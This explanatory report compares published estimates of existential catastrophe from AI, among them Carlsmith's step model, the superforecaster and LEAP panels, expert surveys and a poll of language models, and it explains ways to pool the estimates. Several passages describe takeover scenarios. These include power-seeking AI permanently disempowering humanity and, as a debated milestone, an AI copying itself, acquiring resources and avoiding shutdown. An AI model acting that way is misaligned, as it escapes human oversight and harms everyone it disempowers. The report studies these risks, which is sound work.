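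They differ most about the last step, largely over how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares argues that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't have 90% of the machine's power. If so, there may be little time between a failure large enough to alarm people and one they can't reverse. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually start out poor and improve, as aeroplanes did after first flying only hundreds of feet. He thinks people would therefore see a series of worsening accidents and could respond.

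Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree mainly on this question. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, recruited the superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, funded the work. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform. The table gives their median answers from May 2023. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, but multiplying the estimates through step 4 gives similar chances of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI, 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the difference comes from step 5, the chance that humanity would lose power for good given damage on that scale, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%.

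Step 6 differs from the other steps because whether a permanent loss of power counts as a catastrophe depends largely on values, so a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone special authority on it. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for step 6 with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions about the distant future.

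### Four ways to survive

Other authors start from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list the main ways humanity could get through the next few thousand years and multiply the chances that each one fails. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
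- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

Here, failing to survive means extinction, near-extinction, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include cases where AI has political control over people who otherwise run their own lives.

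Each story has its own difficulty. A technical plateau would have to hold despite the money and talent going into AI. A ban would require every country and company to hold back, though each would gain by carrying on. Alignment has to succeed even though people plan to control AI systems and may compete with them for resources. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

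Cappelen and colleagues work out what several imaginary people should conclude about the risk, given the percentage each person assigns to each story. Each percentage is the chance that a story works if the ones before it have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
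| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist gives each story nine times the probability of failure that the strong optimist does. Multiplying the probabilities for all four stories makes the pessimist's estimate of doom 6,561 times as high as the strong optimist's.

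Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the difficulties rule out strong optimism and that the risk is at least 5%. If all four stories are equally reliable, each needs a better than 53% chance of working to bring the risk below 5%. That seems high for a worldwide ban lasting thousands of years. But the stories don't have to be equally reliable, and someone who is 96% confident in alignment alone gets a risk below 5% whatever she thinks of the other three. Cappelen and colleagues' 5% figure also covers thousands of years, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

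Making one story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safeguard that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without the shock of that disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If better safeguards raised the moderate optimist's figure for oversight from 50% to 60% but lowered the chance of a ban from 50% to 30%, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 7%. Cappelen and colleagues want safety researchers to prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since accidents do harm and preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

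Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics argues in a commentary on the paper that a regulator who kept safety rules weak, hoping for an accident that leads to a ban, would be using the accident's victims as a means to an end. If nobody intends the accident, survival depends on luck, because the accident has to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to wipe out humanity.

Vredenburgh's main objection is that the model treats a single success as ending the danger. That assumption fits what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks, such as a powerful system seizing control, but not accumulative risks, where widespread use of AI gradually weakens institutions until some shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risks to a financial crisis, in which banks run down their reserves for years and nothing alarming happens until they pass a tipping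 point. A technical plateau would not remove this danger, because weaker AI systems could still cause it. If there were a 5% chance of catastrophe even after a success, the moderate optimist's risk would be 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.05, or about 11%. She would also count a future in which people survive with miserable lives as an existential catastrophe, which would raise the figure.

She adds that a decision-maker who considers deployments one at a time may never find a reason to stop, because each one adds too little risk to look alarming, even if the total is large.

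### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks estimates built from many stages tend to come out too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by an alignment researcher, quotes his three reasons. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they suppose that an earlier stage has happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

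Multiplying the stages' separate probabilities can greatly understate the risk. Suppose someone thinks controlling AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of four stages has a 10% chance of going wrong, and if it is hard, each has a 90% chance. Taken separately, every stage has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying these gives a 6% chance that all four do. But a failure at the first stage is strong evidence that the problem is hard, which makes later failures more likely. When each stage's probability takes the earlier failures into account, the figures are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, and their product is 33%.

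Carlsmith agrees that a catastrophe could happen without following the six steps. He calls the product of his six probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. Another of his reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, allowed much more for them. His probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog got a 2.6% chance of extinction or a similar loss from misaligned AI by multiplying five figures:

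- 90% that people build superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them
- 30% that better methods fail too
- 40% that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss
- 80% that it is then able to kill or disempower everyone

He replies that he explicitly assumed each time that the earlier stages had failed. He also points out that people make the opposite mistake of believing a detailed story without multiplying the chances of all its parts. Both points are fair, but he could still have misjudged how much the earlier failures affect the later stages. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than he expected, and the better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third and fourth figures to 60% would triple his total to 7.8%.

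Carlsmith points out that estimating the risk without splitting it into steps can also mislead, because a claim that looks simple may depend on many things going a certain way. He also tried a version with three steps, which again gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was trying to keep his answers consistent.

A better check is to ask people for the total directly and compare it with the product of their answers to the steps. The superforecasters' median total was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This gap may reflect the fallacy, but the two figures needn't match anyway, because a different person may give the median answer at each step. In an earlier round, before the group discussion, the median total was 0.3%, lower than the product of 0.9%. Individual forecasters also differed in which figure was higher. One gave a total of 15% but step answers that multiplied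 to 0.4%, while another gave a total of 12% and answers that multiplied to 16%.

These comparisons suggest that splitting the question into steps can shift an estimate by several times in either direction, but not that it explains the difference between 5% and 77%, since Soares also multiplied probabilities and got 77%.

### Whether everything must go wrong or everything must go right

Someone who gives every step a middling probability will get a low probability for the final outcome, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival. If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6%. If survival instead requires four things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 94%. These estimates can't both be right, but a person with no firm view of any step could easily arrive at either.

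*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, meaning that all six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to happen, and Soares's later work as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions would be enough. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose own total was 30%, complains that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how it might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That is harder to achieve, and he thinks Carlsmith's question leads people to underestimate the risk.

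The four survival stories are structured like Carlsmith's model, because humanity is lost only if all four fail. Middling probabilities for each story therefore still give a low risk. Starting from survival instead of catastrophe can change which questions people think about, but it doesn't remove the tendency toward low estimates.

The right structure depends partly on how many times humanity has to succeed. As with repeated uses of one model, the risks from several developers add up if those risks are independent, but not if the developers all use the same methods and would succeed or fail together. The first working system might also protect everyone from later ones, in which case one success would be enough.

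Dividing the future into smaller steps can also inflate the risk estimate. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, because 99% feels reasonable for a year he knows nothing about. He ends up with a 63% chance of doom over the century. That would be correct if 1% were a well-supported annual risk, but he made up the figure for one year and then used it a hundred times.

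### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Most people who estimate these steps are unsure of their answers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates tried to include that uncertainty in the estimate of the total risk. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps based on Carlsmith's, but asked them to assume that AGI is invented and removed the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 19%, slightly below the 23% average when people estimated the whole risk directly. Bates then used a computer to pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times.

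About half of these runs gave a risk below 3%, while about one in 20 gave 50% or more. The ordinary mean was roughly 15%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root, was 1.6% because very small results pull it down sharply.

A smaller example shows why the typical result is so far below the mean. Suppose there are three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The eight possible combinations give these products:

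| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean is 12.5%, the product of the three 50% averages, but seven of the eight combinations are below it. One low figure pulls the product down, and high figures elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. In Bates's survey, any run that included an answer of 5% came out at 5% or less.

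The simulation has limits, most of which Bates acknowledges. It depends on one model of the danger, in which only one AGI is ever built. It also draws the answer for each step independently, though someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others. Accounting for that link would raise the mean, as with the easy and hard problems earlier. The spread in the results comes from disagreement between people, whose answers can be combined in several ways.

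Bates presents 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk but leaves open whether it would be fair betting odds. It is too low for that, because if the 5,000 runs were equally likely worlds, about 750 of them (15%) would end in catastrophe, rather than the 80 that a 1.6% risk implies. Someone deciding whether to go ahead with AGI therefore needs the mean, 15%.

The spread still matters for deciding what to investigate first. If half the probability is on worlds with almost no risk and half on worlds with a 30% risk, anyone who has to decide today faces a 15% risk. A study that could distinguish between the two would be very valuable, and Bates recommends spending much more on such work. The survey suggests starting with Carlsmith's step 5, whether power-seeking AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave this a 76%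 probability on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. Carlsmith had given it 40% and the superforecasters 5%.

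## What surveys and expert panels have found

The largest disagreements in these step-by-step estimates concern how AI systems and governments will behave in situations nobody has seen yet. Researchers can't measure that, so they have asked groups of knowledgeable people what they believe, a procedure called expert elicitation. Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from well below 1% to above 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in which event researchers ask about, whom they ask and how they word the question.

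### How researchers collect the estimates

People usually answer a one-off survey alone and within minutes. Researchers can reach thousands of people this way, but nobody challenges an answer, and someone who has never thought about a question can still give a number.

A forecasting tournament takes weeks or months. Participants forecast alone, write down their reasons, argue about them in teams and then revise their forecasts. Organisers usually reward accuracy, which doesn't work for a question about extinction by 2100. Instead, they can score the same people on questions that resolve within a few years, give prizes for well-argued reasons, or reward participants for correctly predicting what another group of forecasters will answer.

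Participants in the Delphi method, which Barrett and colleagues adapted for safety cases, also revise their answers, but they stay anonymous. Anonymity stops them from deferring to a famous professor, and seeing one another's reasons reveals when two experts have read a definition differently. The answers may still converge simply because people drift towards the middle.

A standing panel puts new questions to largely the same people at intervals. If its median estimate rises from one year to the next, the members have probably changed their minds. With two separate surveys, the rise could instead be due to different people responding.

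### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figure in this field comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences took part, though each saw only some of the questions. On one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

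The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have this median and mean. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the real answers ran from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in 20 therefore put the risk at 70% or more, so "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" is a poor summary of the group.

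Small changes in the question changed the answers. Another 661 respondents estimated the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, twice as high as for the first question. Yet losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so this event can't be more likely than the first. The phrase probably brought a specific story to mind, which people often find more believable than a general category that includes it.

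The survey contains an even larger effect of this kind. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Anyone who uses such answers as a precise measure of expert belief has to explain which date the experts believe.

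Critics also doubt that the respondents represent the field. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. The organisers checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but they couldn't tell from this whether those who worried about extinction were more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who expect AI to be an existential threat. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high.

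### Questions that don't ask for a probability

A survey that did not suggest extinction to its respondents gave a very different impression. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in over 90 countries. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse. The survey also included an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, reports that only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

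This result is compatible with a median of 5% for extinction. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. The London figure shows that few researchers think about extinction first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, nor does the 2023 figure measure how much they worry about it.

Researchers' views on policy also don't reliably indicate how likely they think catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could hold that view because she considers even that risk too high, or because she is mainly worried about jobs. Another who puts it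 at 20% could oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, avoided part of this difficulty by asking people to compare the risk with their own limit. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, in a 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This comparison is more useful to a decision-maker than a probability alone. But someone whose limit and estimate are both 1% counts the same as someone whose limit and estimate are both 30%, so the 61% can't be converted into an estimate of the risk.

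### Two long debates that changed few minds

Quick answers to a questionnaire may be careless, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people time to debate their forecasts and prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or extinction in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

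| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates across both groups ran from about one in a million to 37%. Months of discussion had hardly brought the two groups closer.

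That could have happened because participants had many other questions to answer and spent little time on AI. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI debated the subject with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

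Lack of effort doesn't explain the disagreement between the two groups. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent about 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups disagreed mainly about what happens after such milestones, so even knowing the events of the next few years would not settle who was right about 2100.

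The gap was much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or human wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group's median was then about 40% and the sceptics' about 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently expected AI to become very powerful and possibly very harmful, but they thought it would take much longer and that killing nearly everyone was much harder than the concerned group supposed. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to demand strong evidence for any claim that it won't, whereas the concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody showed otherwise. A few weeks of argument about AI are unlikely to change such general assumptions.

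These two studies predate most of the recent progress in AI, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. The participants' failure to converge is still relevant, because it shows that bringing well-informed people together is not enough to produce an agreed number.

### The 2026 panel

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The main event they forecast was a catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

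The panel members gave answers for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

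The rapid figures are five times the slow ones for 2050 and 2100, and about 12 times for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether deaths would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith and Soares had the same disagreement when they discussed whether warnings would come in time.

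The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of it to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some experts gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in every kind of disaster, including wars and pandemics with other causes as well. The panel's figure for AI therefore includes disasters that are not alignment failures, such as a pandemic that somebody designs with an obedient AI.

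Both rows of the table are conditional probabilities, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. Combining them would require the probability of each world and a figure for the moderate progress between them. *Introducing LEAP* had earlier seemed to provide the probability of each world, reporting that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. A reader who checked the full report objected in a comment that this was not what the experts had answered.

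The objection was right, because the experts were forecasting what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The organisers can count those votes in 2030, but the forecast percentage is not necessarily the probability of the scenario. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to describe it as rapid. She would answer 23%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise no chance that anyone does. She would also answer 23%, but in her case it is the probability of rapid progress. Using the 23% to weight the two rows of the table would therefore give a precise-looking figure with no clear meaning.

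### Why a Delphi study gave much higher figures

Another recent study seems at first to contradict the panel. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk, in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were.

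Among the five risks with the most severe expected harm, the highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. AI misalignment was about 17%. In a second scenario, which assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, misalignment fell to 9%. All 24 risks stayed above 5% in that scenario, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

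The LEAP experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1%, even with rapid progress. But the Delphi study's definition of "catastrophe" includes much smaller events. More than a million deaths would qualify, whereas LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is over 800 million people. So would more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith uses as a comparison, would meet it at a cost of about $170 billion.

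The LEAP panel's forecasts show how much the threshold matters. Its members also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert put this at 62% by 2050. Assuming such an event happens by then, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. This implies about a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) of such an event by 2031.

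| Event | Who answered | By 2030 or 2031 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, median | About 16% | 62% |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm, from one type of risk | Delphi experts, mean | 13% to 22% for the five most severe risks | Not asked |
| Death of over a tenth of humanity | LEAP experts, median | 0.08% to 1% | 1% to 5% |

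The panel's near-term figure for the small event is between 16 and 200 times its figure for the large one, the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi study's highest figure is between 22 and 270 times the panel's figure for the large event. The different thresholds could therefore explain most of the apparent conflict. They probably don't explain all of it, because the panel's small event requires only 50 deaths, far fewer than the Delphi study's million, and covers all AI risks together, while each Delphi figure covers only one.

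Several features of the Delphi study push its figures up. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise, as happened in the 2023 survey. The experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people often specialise in a risk because they think it is serious. Some had put themselves forward for the study. The researchers also acknowledge that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

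The scale may have confused some respondents. It puts a million deaths at the same level as a worldwide slide into permanent dictatorship, though many people would consider the second far worse. An 11% chance that inequality and unemployment prove catastrophic is hard to believe if "catastrophic" means a million deaths within five years, but easy to believe if it means $100 billion in lost income spread over many countries. The figures don't show which meaning the experts had in mind.

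The estimates for the 24 risks also can't simply be added together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could belong to several. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon is both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, since they never asked for the joint probability. The study is better evidence about which risks experts consider most pressing than about the total probability of catastrophe.

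### Who turns up to answer

Estimates can depend as much on who answers as on which outcome they are asked about. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They used the extinction-or-disempowerment question from 2023 but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

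The figure before the event is already three times the AI researchers' mean of 16.2%. Part of the difference must come from the added assumption, which rules out futures where governments step in. The format probably contributed too, because the researchers in 2023 typed in a number, while the Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, six of which started at or above the researchers' median of 5%. The middle option was "roughly a coin flip", so someone with no firm view who picked the middle would count as 50%. More than two years had also passed, during which AI improved greatly.

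Self-selection is probably a larger factor, because people who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title are likely to take its argument seriously already. In answer to another survey question before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In surveys using the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The dates and respondents' ages differ, but a gap of more than 50 points between two groups at one university is hard to explain without self-selection.

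The event also shows how easily such estimates change. After about an hour, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, which is more than twice the researchers' median estimate. They may have learned something important, or they may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

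*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who were about to attend a 2026 summit on existential security. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

| Group | Date | Condition or time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
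| 89 people at a Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | AI companies largely unimpeded | 40% to 60% | 50.5% |

A commenter on the summit survey complains of an echo chamber. He says the organisers choose guests partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by central figures in that group, and then present their answers as the view of the field's leaders. He guesses that the guests represent about 30% of thinking on the subject.

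The guests might also be right, since they have studied the danger more closely than most AI researchers. Studying AI risk may make people worried, or they may study it because they were already worried, and a single survey can't distinguish the two. The same uncertainty affects *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Surveying more people from the same community would make the average more precise but not more representative.

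### Asking 241 language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question, running each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI rather than misuse, competition or careless organisations.

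The models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 human experts working separately would be. Like the models in the panels that Barrett and colleagues propose, these models share much of their training text, which probably includes the 2023 question and its published results. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour in similar ways. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and the models' 10% does lie between the human median of 5% and the human mean of 16.2%.

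Surveying more models adds little if their errors are strongly correlated. Under a standard formula, *n* respondents whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. If *r* were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, both 241 models and 1,000 models would be worth about two independent ones.

Some of the variation between models is harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the lowest-priced models to 13.2% among the highest-priced. Perhaps more capable models evaluate the arguments better, or their estimates reflect information about their own abilities. They may also just have absorbed more of the literature that warns about AI. Newer models, which are also generally more capable, did not give higher estimates than older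 ones. Kauk suggests withholding published risk estimates from a model's training and then asking it the question. If its answer stayed near 10%, the surveys could not explain it, but other writing about AI still could.

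## Turning conflicting estimates into one credence or a range

These estimates conflict even after long debate. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group ended with a median of 20% for extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. A decision-maker with no reason to prefer either group might average the two figures, but the result varies by a factor of about six depending on the kind of average used.

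### Three averages of the same two figures

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the two figures divided by two:

(0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006, or about 10.1%.

The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.20 × 0.0012) = 0.01549, or about 1.5%.

The geometric mean of odds combines estimates after converting each probability to odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% becomes 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The geometric mean of those odds is about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or 1.7%.

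A government that approves a project only if the risk is below 5% would refuse if its advisers used the arithmetic mean and approve if they used either of the other formulas, even though the underlying estimates are the same. An adviser who knows this can pick the formula that gives the answer she wants, so a group should agree on its formula before it sees the estimates.

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the correct credence and that each is equally likely to be the one. Its weakness is that it can never fall below half the higher figure. If the sceptics lowered their estimate to one in a million, the mean would only fall from 10.1% to 10.0%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%, and if the sceptics answered zero, it would be zero whatever the other group thought.

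The plain geometric mean is hard to recommend because it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Applied to the two groups' chances of survival, 80% and 99.88%, it gives 89.4%. Applied to their chances of catastrophe, it gives 1.5%. These total only 90.9%, though one of the two outcomes must happen. Scaling both figures up until they add to 100% gives 1.7% for catastrophe. This is the same result as the geometric mean of odds, which therefore corrects the problem.

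The geometric mean of odds suits people who are all judging roughly the same evidence, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It also gives the same answer whether people average before or after they learn something new. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying each group's odds by ten and then averaging gives 14.8%, and so does averaging first. With the arithmetic mean, the groups' new credences of 71% and 1.2% average 36%, but updating the old average of 10.1% gives 53%. For someone who thinks one of the groups has the correct credence, 53% is right, because the concerned group gave the new evidence a higher probability and so should now get more than half the weight.

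Averaging odds doesn't always lower the result. Axios lists a P(doom) of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. The arithmetic mean of these is 60%, but the geometric mean of odds is 98%, because averaging odds of 9,999 to 1 with odds of 1 to 4 gives more weight to the more extreme estimate. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments is a reason to distrust such certainty, so anyone who averages odds should first allow for the chance that an argument is wrong. If Yampolskiy's argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk were 20% in that case, his figure would fall to 92% and the pooled one to 63%.

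All three averages assume that people have largely the same evidence. Suppose two engineers each start with a 10% credence that a bridge is unsound. One tests the steel, the other tests the foundations, and each gets a good result that lowers their credence to 1%. Any average of their credences is 1%, but if the tests err independently, someone who learns both results should have a credence of about 0.1%. The two groups in the AI debate had exchanged arguments for eight weeks, so an average makes more sense for them.

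The arithmetic mean is the easiest of the three to defend for a single decision that can't wait. The two groups disagree about how the world works, and further argument barely changed their views, so it seems more likely that one group is badly wrong than that both are slightly off in opposite directions. The geometric mean of odds is better for combining estimates from many forecasters who share an outlook, where most of the variation is noise.

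### Weighting people by their record

Equal weights make sense only when there is no reason to trust one group more than the other. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method for setting the weights by testing the experts. Analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

In Cooke's method, experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high values, and should be 90% sure that the truth lies between the low and the high. Experts get more weight for being well calibrated and giving narrow ranges, but none if their calibration is too poor.

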